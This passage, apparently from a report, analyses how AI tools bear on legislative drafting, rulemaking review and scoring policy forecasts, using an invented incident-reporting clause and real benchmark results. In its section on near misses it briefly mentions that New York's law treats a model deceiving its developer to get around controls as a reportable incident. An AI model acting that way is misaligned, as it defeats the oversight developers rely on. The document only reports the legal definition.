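| Legal authority | 1 hour | Find the relevant provisions | A court |
| Conflict with federal or constitutional law | 8 hours | Find cases and arguments | A court |
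| Loopholes and unintended coverage | 3 hours | Suggest situations to test | A specialist, if she finds them before enactment |
| Enforceability | 2 hours | Little | The Attorney General's experience with real cases |

The total is 18.5 hours.

### Going through the clause

The lawyer starts with the cross-references. She confirms that section 12(a) is the reporting duty, that the Act defines "developer" and "serious incident", and that no other section still relies on the old 15-day deadline. Software is good at this. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* describes the US House of Representatives' Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. The invented clause passes this step because every term is defined and every section number is right.

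Next she looks for other statutes that cover the same events. A hospital that develops its own AI system may already have to report injuries to the health department, and the state's public records law might let journalists request those reports. A search tool can list such laws quickly, and if it flags a conflict between the clause and the hospital law, the lawyer can read both to check. A finding of no conflict is as hard to check as the omissions in an evidence review. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, makes the same point about case law. A lawyer can judge whether a rule fits the holding of one case but would struggle to verify that it fits all relevant precedent. He concludes that agencies shouldn't use a language model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the analysis.

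Checking legal authority is usually quick for a state statute, because state legislatures have broad power to make laws. It takes longer if the Attorney General wants to impose the 72 hours by regulation, because the lawyer must then find a statute that permits it. For federal agencies, this step has become less predictable. As National Law Review's *When the Auditor Is an Algorithm* explains, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts must decide for themselves whether an agency acted within its authority. An agency's reasonable reading of its powers now offers less protection.

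A developer could also argue that Congress has displaced state law, that the duty burdens trade between states, or that compulsory reports violate free speech. These arguments take the most time to review because the lawyer has to read cases on each and estimate how a judge would apply them to a new kind of law. President Trump's December 2025 order on a national AI policy framework makes a lawsuit more likely because it directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order can't override a state statute by itself. A specialist can say whether the clause would probably survive a challenge, but the question stays open until a court rules on it.

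She finds the flaw when she looks for loopholes by applying the law to an invented incident. Suppose that on 1 March a developer's system gives a wrong instruction at a chemical plant and three workers are badly hurt. The developer's engineers suspect the system that evening. The company investigates until 30 July, concludes that its system caused the injuries, and reports them on 1 August. Under section 2(f), the event became a "serious incident" only when the developer made its determination on 30 July, so the report is on time, five months after the injuries. A developer that never finishes its investigation doesn't have to report the incident.

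The old 15-day deadline had the same loophole. The bill shortens only the period after the determination, so the public would get a warning at most 12 days earlier, however long the investigation took. This weakens the memo's recommendation, which relied on earlier warning.

The lawyer could change the definition to cover any event that a developer "has reason to believe" caused the harm. The 72 hours would then start on the evening of 1 March, but companies would also report more false alarms. She can explain this trade-off, but the legislator has to decide whether to accept it.

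The same step can reveal that a clause covers too many people or too few. The Next Web gives an example from Congress, where a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. A cross-reference check wouldn't catch this, because the definition exists and the bill uses it consistently.

The lawyer may also notice the flaw when checking whether the provision can be enforced. To penalise a late report, the Attorney General has to prove when the developer discovered the incident, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. Under section 2(f), he also has to prove that the developer reached a conclusion it had strong reasons to delay.

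A current language model might well find this loophole if the aide gave it the whole Act and asked how a developer could avoid reporting. If she gave it only the new subsection, its answer would be a guess, because the flawed words are in section 2(f). Including the rest of the Act takes her almost no effort, and she can check any loophole the model finds by reading two provisions.

### How much time do drafting offices have?

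The Office of the Legislative Counsel in the House of Representatives turns members' ideas into bills. Its head, Warren Burke, reported in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) that the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress (2023–2024). It had 68 attorneys in 2024. That is about 764 documents per attorney over two years, or a little over five working hours per document.

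This average covers everything from a short amendment to a defence bill of more than a thousand pages, and it excludes time in the queue. Burke gives no turnaround times, but he describes backlogs and says that reducing them is a priority. As a rough comparison, the 18.5 hours assumed for the incident clause is about three and a half times the average time the office can spend on a document.

The office doesn't review everything in full. Burke describes a new "formatting only" track, in which staff put a client's text into the proper form without any legal review. This sensibly saves lawyers' time, since many bills have little chance of passing and some members only want to make a statement. But a bill can then look professionally drafted even though no lawyer in the office has considered whether it works.

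Hiring more lawyers helps only gradually because the lawyers who know a field best also have to train the new ones. The office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, while average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, the cost of checking depends on this kind of experience, which an office can't build as quickly as it can buy computing power.

It isn't clear how much AI has added to the workload. The often-repeated claim that the office spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would writing them comes from one anonymous person who has advised on the technology. The Next Web, which traces the claim to a Politico article, also quotes Burke's March 2026 testimony. He expected AI to increase the workload in the near term, but he said that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review whether a human or a computer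 wrote it. This makes sense, because a reviewer who didn't write the text has to find out what its author wanted. For example, the office's former head, Wade Ballou, says that AI struggles to tell whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. To fix that, the lawyer has to ask the member's staff.

The number of requests doesn't show a surge in AI-drafted bills either. Compared with the previous Congress, requests rose by 72% in the first 60 days of the current one, but by only 5.7% over the first 13 months. Excluding the first 60 days, requests fell by about 6%, from 18,708 in the previous Congress to 17,616 in the current one. If AI is straining the office, the cause is probably longer or worse drafts.

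### The Transportation Department's 20-minute rule

The US Department of Transportation's plan to write regulations with Google's Gemini began with a demonstration to more than 100 employees in December 2025. ProPublica reports that the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced a document that looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency proposes a rule. One staffer recalled that it appeared to be missing the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people must obey.

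According to one attendee, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. That may be a fair estimate of its share of the pages, since the explanation that precedes a rule is often far longer than the rule, but it overstates Gemini's share of the work if the remaining 10 to 20% includes the regulatory text. The incident clause is only one sentence long, but a lawyer could take more than two days to review it.

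The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini taking no more than 20 minutes to produce the first draft. After that, under Executive Order 12866, which has governed White House review since 1993, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has up to 90 days for most reviews, and the public should usually get at least 60 days to comment. The final version of a significant rule goes back for another review of up to 90 days. The Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules, then requires 30 days before most rules take effect. The stages after drafting add up to 270 days, not counting the time officials need to answer the comments.

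White House review often takes less than the maximum, and some comment periods are shorter. But if drafting used to take a year and now takes 30 days, the whole process shrinks from about 21 months to about 10, provided the draft is good enough not to cause delays later.

A staffer cited by ProPublica said that by January the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department also has fewer attorneys to check such drafts, with a net loss of more than 100 since Trump returned to office. In August, SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reported warnings from former federal officials that courts may overturn AI-assisted rules.

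The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) then issued an AI policy, dated 26 August. When staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. This is stricter than the attitude at the demonstration, but the policy doesn't specify how thorough the validation has to be, so an employee might think that correcting typos is enough. The policy's own effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026", a placeholder that its reviewers missed.

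### Why a proofread rule can still fail

Federal agencies must show reasoned decision-making, which means considering the relevant evidence and arguments and explaining how these led to the rule. Courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". As Ascher summarises the Supreme Court's test, an agency fails if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to pass as expert judgment.

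The test comes from a case about the Transportation Department itself, Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm. In October 1981 the department dropped a requirement for cars to have automatic seat belts or airbags, partly because it expected manufacturers to install belts that drivers could simply detach. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the decision was arbitrary because the department hadn't considered requiring airbags alone, which would have avoided the problem with belts. A proofreader could have confirmed every sentence of the department's explanation without noticing that omission.

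An AI-drafted rule can fail in the same way. A federal agency might propose the 72-hour deadline, and small developers might comment that they have nobody on duty at weekends and need a week. If the AI's summary of the comments omits this objection and the agency never answers it, a court might strike the rule down even though everything in the published text is true. Ascher points out in an essay on first principles that an agency may be unable to validate an AI summary of thousands of comments without rereading them.

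Ascher also argues, more ambitiously, that an agency can't satisfy the law by proofreading a language model's output. Officials would have to confirm independently that the reasoning is complete and sound, which he thinks could take about as much human judgment as an ordinary rulemaking. If courts agreed, agencies would lose much of the time they saved on drafting. Ascher calls these arguments untested. Senior officials have always signed documents that junior staff wrote, and a court may see little difference if the officials can explain the reasons as their own. The argument from missing alternatives is safer because it relies on a test that courts have applied for decades and applies regardless of who wrote the rule.

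State legislatures don't generally have to give reasons for their statutes, so the memo's clause wouldn't face this test if it became law as part of a bill. That makes it easier to defend in court, but it means no judge will review the reasoning behind it.

### What a court catches, and when

Court review can come long after the government has acted on an AI's output. In 2025, two staffers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) fed descriptions of National Endowment for the Humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026, about a year after they were made. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only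 provided context, but the court held the government responsible because its staff had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results.

The ruling rests on free speech and equal protection, so it doesn't show that courts object to AI as such. The prompts were useful evidence because they contained the government's criterion in plain words. But under the Transportation Department's new policy, generative AI prompts and outputs disappear after 7 days unless someone transfers them to an official recordkeeping system. A typical comment period lasts about 60 days, so the prompts behind a proposed rule could be gone well before anyone considers suing.

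Opponents of a rule may not know that an agency used AI to write it. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, argues in a forthcoming paper that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can go undetected. Her abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Courts normally presume that officials did their jobs properly, and a challenger who can't tell how an agency wrote a rule has little chance of proving otherwise. The challenger can still attack errors that are visible in the rule itself.

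A court also reviews a provision only if someone brings a case. The general deadline for suing the federal government is six years, so someone may challenge a federal rule long after companies have reorganised their work around it. The loophole in the incident clause could go unreviewed even longer, because developers benefit from it and won't sue, and the injured workers may never learn that a report was missing. A judge would probably consider the loophole only if the Attorney General tried to penalise a developer for a late report and the developer cited section 2(f).

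### Can AI shorten the review itself?

Some of the trouble in Congress may come from how people use AI. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) argues that the results are bad when AI is the only step between a policy idea and a legal text. If staff used it repeatedly, as one tool in a longer exchange, Congress might recover some of the drafting expertise it has lost. An aide who spent an hour asking a model how companies could evade her clause would send the lawyers a better draft, with the policy choices already made.

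Tools for narrow legal questions already exist. House Republicans have Byrd Bot, which tests bill text against the Byrd Rule, under which senators can remove non-budgetary provisions from certain budget bills. Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026) reports that it also suggests changes to the text. Its users hope to find problems before the Senate does, so it serves as a proxy check with a fairly short feedback delay. The drafting office is less well equipped. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that the office's lawyers can't use commercially available AI, although The Next Web reports that a group of staff is now evaluating Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

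Claims about the time saved can be very large. DOGE pitched a tool called SweetREX to the federal housing department as a way to cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a slide in which the review of more than 100,000 public comments falls from about 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that these assumptions were "wildly incorrect". The 36-hour baseline supports that criticism, because it allows only about 1.3 seconds per comment. Either the baseline is wrong or officials were not reading most of the comments.

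Accuracy tests give some reason for caution, though they need careful reading. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17 to 33% of test questions, but those figures are now out of date. More recently, the Congressional Research Service, which writes impartial analysis for members of Congress, found that language models met its accuracy standards for bill summaries only about 3% of the time, according to Govly's (2026) summary of a June 2026 hearing.

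That poor result may partly reflect a strict standard. Small error rates compound, as in Liang's 100-step example. If a single error fails a 30-claim summary, and each claim independently has an 89% chance of being right, only about 3% of summaries will pass ($0.89^{30} \approx 0.03$).

A model with that error rate would be useful to a lawyer who planned to check everything anyway, but dangerous for an aide who relied on its output unchecked. Summarising a bill is also easier than reviewing one, because a summary only has to cover the bill's text.

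The assumed hours for the incident clause give a rough idea of how much time AI might save. If software does the whole cross-reference step and halves the time needed to search other statutes, the lawyer saves 2.5 of her 18.5 hours, or 14%. If it also halves the work on constitutional conflicts and loopholes, the saving rises to 8 hours, or 43%. She will save much less than that if she has to repeat each search in which the software finds no problem.

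She could find out how far to trust it by testing it on past cases. Ascher suggests a similar test for public comments, in which an agency would run a model on past rulemakings and compare its summaries with the agency's own analysis. A drafting office could collect 50 old bills whose loopholes came to light in court or through later amendments, give the original texts to an AI reviewer, and count how many loopholes it finds. Older cases may appear in the model's training data, so the office should prefer recent or obscure ones. Lawyers would need some weeks to prepare the test, but the office could use the results across thousands of bills to judge how far to trust a review that finds no loopholes.

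## When can a forecast of a policy's effects be scored?

The memo's forecast is "If the legislature adopts this duty, serious incidents will fall by a fifth within three years." Even years from now, the aide couldn't score this as written, because it leaves out the current number of incidents, who would count them, and whether the three years start when the bill passes or when it takes effect. It also leaves out a probability, so the aide can't tell whether the predicted fall is meant to be nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not.

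### What a scorable forecast needs

A scorable forecast has a date, an outcome that people can measure, and a named source that settles what happened. Resolution is the point at which that source gives the answer. If the forecast also has a probability, the usual way to grade it is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

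$$B = (p - o)^2$$

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | It happens | $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ |
| 80% | It doesn't happen | $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$ |

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some papers add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she believes that an event has a 70% chance, she expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she says 100% to sound decisive.

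A single score is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because one in five events with an 80% chance should fail to happen. Establishing a track record takes dozens of resolved questions, and the accuracy of AI forecasters has been measured mostly on questions that resolve quickly.

Here is a scorable version of the memo's forecast. It assumes that the invented state's Attorney General publishes a yearly count of incidents, and the probability is invented too:

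> If the 72-hour duty takes effect by 1 January 2027 and stays in force through 2029, there is a 35% chance that the state will have at least 20% fewer serious incidents in 2029 than in 2026. The source is the Attorney General's report on 2029, if it appears by the end of 2030. An incident counts if an AI system caused a death, a serious injury or property damage above $1 million, whether or not the developer has finished investigating. If the duty doesn't take effect or the report doesn't appear, the forecast is void.

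The definition of an incident needs the most care. If the forecast used the invented Act's own definition, developers could produce the predicted drop by leaving investigations open, which is a loophole in section 2(f). If the legislature closed the loophole, the count might jump in 2029 only because the wording had changed. The Attorney General therefore has to count both years on the same basis.

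An AI system can write a forecast in this form as easily as in the vague one, so the aide loses nothing by asking for it. She still can't find out before 2030 whether the forecast was right.

### The wait for data

Real AI laws involve similar waits. The last column below assumes that a measurement needs at least one full year under the law, and it allows no time for compiling the figures.

| Law | Duties begin | Earliest measurement |
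|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | January 2028, probably later |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Illinois, audits | 2028 | 2029 |
| EU, high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2028 | August 2029 |
| EU, older high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | August 2031 |

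The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the closest law to the memo's bill. It gives developers of the largest AI models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It avoids the loophole in the memo's bill because the 72 hours also start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. From 1 January 2028, a state office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals.

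The first report will give a count but nothing to compare it with, since the office has no reports from before the law. A second report, in 2029 at the earliest, will allow a comparison between two years, both under the law. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an outside forecaster depends on the totals the office chooses to release.

The totals may also be too small to be useful, because the Act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. If incidents occur independently, a fall of one fifth can be distinguished from chance, at two standard deviations, only if the first year had at least about 180 incidents. With 180, the count would drop by 36, and the standard deviation of the difference would be $\sqrt{180 + 144} = 18$. A fall from five incidents to four would be almost no evidence of a real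 decline.

Start dates can also move. High-risk AI systems in the EU include those that employers use in hiring and lenders use in credit checks. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the rules on such systems. An amendment postponed the date for stand-alone systems by 16 months, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A forecast of the rules' effects "by the end of 2027" would have covered 17 months of the rules being in effect under the old timetable, but now covers less than one. It's safer to set the resolution date relative to when the rules begin to apply, for example two years afterward.

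Even then, the rules will reach many systems slowly. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), they apply to systems already on the market only if the design changes significantly after the start date. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A 2028 figure for all high-risk systems would therefore include many that the rules don't yet cover, and would probably understate the rules' effect on the systems they do cover.

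### Laws that never take effect

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Supporters expected it to make catastrophes less likely, while opponents expected it to drive developers out of the state and discourage them from releasing open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so neither side's forecast can be scored.

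Most bills fail, and a void forecast costs its author nothing. Someone who makes bold predictions about 20 bills, of which two pass, has a record of two scored forecasts. These two are also unlikely to be typical, because a bill often passes only after its sponsors have removed the parts with the largest effects. (Whether a bill will pass is a separate forecast, and a vote can settle it much sooner.)

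A law's passage isn't enough to make a forecast of its effects scorable, because the law may be replaced before it takes effect. In 2024, Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the country, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. According to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and it cleared both chambers by 9 May. The governor signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law would have taken effect.

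The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 to automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the replacement drops the old law's yearly impact assessments and its duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It instead gives people notice that a system is in use, an explanation of adverse decisions, and a chance to ask for human review. A forecast of what the old law's impact assessments would achieve therefore can't simply carry over to the replacement.

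Enforcement is on hold as well. The AI company xAI sued over the old law in April 2026, and a court order that both sides requested also covers its replacement. The order bars the Attorney General from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final implementing rules to file that request, and the state had not adopted them as of 26 October. The rules are due by 1 January 2027. If the state adopts them that day, xAI takes its full 28 days and the court takes three months to rule, the Attorney General will not be able to act on violations that occur before mid-May 2027.

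A condition such as "if Colorado regulates AI" could mean that the state has passed a law, that the law has taken effect, or that someone enforces it. Suppose someone had predicted that complaints about AI in hiring would fall by 2027 "if Colorado enacts SB 24-205". The state did enact it, so the forecast would resolve, and it might score badly even though no company ever had to obey the law.

A partial remedy is to ask the AI system for two forecasts, such as a 35% chance that incidents fall by 20% if the duty takes effect and a 25% chance if it doesn't. One of the two can then always be scored, as long as someone counts the incidents either way. No outcome can test the ten-point gap between them, which looks like the forecast of the duty's effect, because the state can't both have the duty and not have it.

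### What would have happened anyway?

Suppose the duty takes effect and incidents fall by the predicted fifth. The forecast gets a good Brier score, but the duty may have had nothing to do with the fall. For example, if the state usually has about 50 incidents a year but had 62 in 2026, the legislature may have acted because of the bad year. A return to 50 would be a 19% drop even if the duty had no effect. Companies might also have made their systems safer to win customers.

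A before-and-after comparison can also make a successful policy look like a failure. Suppose a law reduces the true number of incidents from 50 to 40, but its new reporting deadline and penalties raise the share that companies report from 60% to 90%. The official count then rises from 30 to 36, so the law appears to have increased incidents.

A forecast of a policy's effects is hard to score because nobody can observe the counterfactual, what would have happened without the policy. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Laboratories to Language Models* gives the example of American export controls on chip technology. If China caught up with Western chipmaking within five years, it would be hard to tell how much the controls had sped this up.

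Researchers can estimate a counterfactual if they have something to compare with. In a difference-in-differences design, they subtract the change in a similar place that didn't adopt the policy. If incidents fell from 62 to 50 in the memo's state and from 60 to 52 in a neighbouring state without the duty, the estimated effect is

$$(50 - 62) - (52 - 60) = -4$$

or about 7% fewer than the 54 incidents expected without the duty. This works only if the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend.

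The design works poorly for AI laws because the same few companies sell the same models everywhere. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours. But a company that builds a team to meet New York's deadline will probably report faster in California too. The comparison would then show little difference between the states even if New York's law had greatly changed the company's behaviour.

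A threshold in a law can also create a comparison group. In New York, the 72-hour duty covers all developers of the largest models, but the civil penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Researchers could compare companies just above that threshold with companies just below it, but very few companies train models this large, so there probably aren't enough for a comparison.

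A lottery is the most reliable way to measure a policy's effects. A regulator that can inspect only a third of developers in the first year could choose them at random, then compare them with the other developers before inspecting those too. This adds little to the cost of the inspections, but the regulator has to plan it before the law takes effect, and with a few dozen companies the comparison would detect only large effects.

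The Georgetown article expresses cautious hope for another option, testing a proposed institution in thousands of simulations where language models play the people. It gives a more than 10% chance that researchers will find such tests worthwhile by the end of the decade. Simulations might expose a consequence that nobody had thought of. But before researchers could trust simulated estimates of an effect, they would have to compare them with the measured effects of real policies, and few of those measurements exist.

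If researchers plan to evaluate a policy, a forecaster can predict the result. For example, "By the end of 2031, the state's evaluation will estimate that the duty cut incidents by at least 10%" is a forecast about cause and effect that can be scored, although the score is only as reliable as the evaluation.

### Rare disasters

Much of AI governance aims to prevent disasters that may never have happened before. Suppose a policy cuts the yearly chance of some disaster from 2% to 1%, or from one every 50 years on average to one every 100. The policy would be a great success, but we would need centuries of data to detect the change.

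A likelihood ratio measures how much better one explanation predicts the record than another does. Here it compares the 1% rate with the 2% rate. A ratio of 20 would move someone who considered both equally likely to about 95% confidence that the policy had worked. If disasters strike independently at a constant rate, the ratio after $T$ years with $k$ disasters is

$$LR = \frac{e^{-0.01T}(0.01T)^k}{e^{-0.02T}(0.02T)^k} = e^{0.01T} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

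Each year that passes raises the ratio by about 1%, and each disaster halves it. If the policy works, $T$ years bring $0.01T$ disasters on average. Ratios multiply, so it is easier to add up their logarithms, and the expected logarithm is

$$0.01T - 0.01T \ln 2 \approx 0.00307\,T$$

This reaches $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ after about 976 years, or roughly 980. (Treating each year as a single yes-or-no event gives 960.)

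Even with no disasters, the ratio would take 300 years to reach 20, and the chance of such a run is only 5% even at the lower rate. After ten years without a disaster, the ratio is 1.1, enough to raise someone's confidence from 50% to 52.5%. A minister who cites a decade without a disaster as proof that a policy worked has almost no evidence, and the same is true of a critic who calls the policy a failure after one disaster.

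Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can provide evidence sooner. If there are 100 near misses for every disaster and the policy halves both, near misses fall from two a year to one. By the same calculation, the wait is then 100 times shorter, at a little under ten years. That is a long time for a legislator, but short enough for a regulator to plan around.

Counting near misses in place of disasters works only if both have the same causes. A policy might stop the simple failures behind most near misses and do nothing about the unusual ones that kill people. Near misses are also easier to leave unreported than disasters, so the count depends heavily on what companies have to disclose. In New York, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's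 deception of its developer to get around controls counts even without an injury, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York will therefore receive reports of some near misses but not of others that would be just as informative.

### How accurate are official estimates?

Government economists have estimated the effects of rules for decades, and other researchers have checked some of the estimates against the outcomes. These checks provide a human baseline for AI forecasts. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety. Predicted total costs were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

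The officials were better at predicting the cost for each factory or product. For rules from the two main American agencies in the sample, these unit costs were often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. Totals were wrong mainly because officials misjudged how much change the rule would cause. If a filter costs $1 million, as predicted, but only 60 of an expected 100 factories install one, the total is $60 million instead of $100 million. The 40 factories without filters don't get cleaner, so Harrington and colleagues suspect that officials overestimated benefits too.

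Later evidence on benefits is mixed. In reviews by the research group Resources for the Future, 10 of 22 estimates of benefits were too high by at least 25%, according to a summary by the Cato Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation.

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes several other reviews of costs, including one by the White House budget office in 2005 and one of British rules in 2006.

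| Review | Estimates | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total costs | 28 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| White House budget office, costs | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British rules, costs | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Resources for the Future, benefits | 22 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

"About right" generally means within 25% of the later figure. The rows overlap, since the White House review took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. (Simpson's own summary of their study lists 15 overestimates, which would bring the total to 29 rules, so human reviews of forecasts need their sums checked too.)

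Simpson argues that the table doesn't show that officials exaggerate costs, or that readers should mark every estimate down. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $80 million and a 20% chance of costing $180 million. The correct average is $100 million, yet an official who predicts that figure will be too high four times out of five. When Simpson tested for bias allowing for this, he couldn't reject the hypothesis that the estimates were right on average. He had only 18 usable pairs of figures, so the test could easily have missed a real bias. His stronger conclusion is that the estimates were inaccurate, whether or not they were biased.

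Industry's estimates look worse. In a 1997 study of 12 rules that Simpson cites, 11 of the industry estimates were more than double the later cost. An AI system that takes its cost figure from a company's consultation response would repeat that error, and a citation check wouldn't reveal it, because the company did give that figure.

Good statistics seem to make forecasts more accurate. For eight Dutch environmental rules, the predicted total of just over €12 billion was only 13% above the later estimate, and the researchers credited the quality of Dutch data. AI regulators have few comparable statistics so far. Reviewers also study the rules they can find figures for, so estimates for rules without good data may be even less accurate than the table suggests.

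These reviews took a long time. The White House review of 2005 covered rules that began between 1976 and 1995, so even the newest rule was about ten years old. An aide with an AI-written cost estimate can't wait that long, but she can use the old record as a starting point. Officials' estimates were within 25% of the real cost roughly a third of the time, so she should assume that the AI system's single figure has about the same chance of being that close, unless the system has a better record of its own.

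## Does AI accuracy on quickly resolved forecasts carry over to policy forecasts?

The aide can't find out before 2030 whether her AI system's forecast of serious incidents was right, but she can test the system on other forecasts within months. She could ask it 100 questions that resolve by the summer, such as whether a given bill will get a committee hearing, and score the answers. If it does well, she has some reason to trust its three-year forecast too.

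This proxy check assumes that a system with good scores on questions that resolve soon is also accurate on questions that resolve late or never. People make a similar assumption when they trust a surgeon's record. That is reasonable if the next operation is much like the earlier ones, but a record of stitching cuts is much weaker evidence that a surgeon can do a heart transplant.

Researchers have scored AI forecasts of news events, the results of economics experiments, and what happened after a social media platform changed its rules. None of these is a forecast of a law's effects, but some come closer than others.

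### News events

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated that AI would draw level in November 2026. In July, slightly earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

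The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, though teams are more accurate, and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the institute also lists the old baseline among its caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

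In a more recent comparison on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions, which resolved between January and May 2026. The bot team scored -1.25 against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from -4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored -20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

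On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that such wins are more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that the best AI systems are now roughly level with very good human forecasters on questions like the Cup's.

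There is reason to doubt that this record applies to the memo. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters tested by August had scored worse than that price and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters hadn't reliably beaten it either. Staying close to a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but no market trades on whether serious incidents in one state will fall by a fifth.

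AI systems also do best where data are plentiful. *Telling the Future* argues that their main advantage over people is that they can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. This fits the ForecastBench results, where AI systems caught up on the data-series questions before the market questions. A new kind of law has few precedents, so this advantage should be smaller when forecasting its effects.

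The time horizon matters too. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions skew towards the shortest horizons. A 2015 study of human forecasters, described in the Hindustan Times, gives modest evidence that skill carries over to longer ones. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, but the memo's forecast covers more than three times those 300 days.

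### Results of experiments

News questions are about what will happen, while the legislator wants to know what difference her duty will make. Vivalt (2026) tested AI models on the second type of question in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Economists often publish a plan, called a pre-registration, before they have a study's results. Vivalt gave the models plans for studies whose results first came out in 2026 and asked them to predict the effects. The models couldn't search the web, and she scored each one only on papers that came out after its knowledge cut-off. This left 862 questions from 21 papers for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose cut-off is 30 April 2026.

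The studies measured everything from test scores to shop purchases, so Vivalt converted the effects into a common unit. A standardised effect is the difference between the treated group's average and the control group's average, divided by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how much individual results vary:

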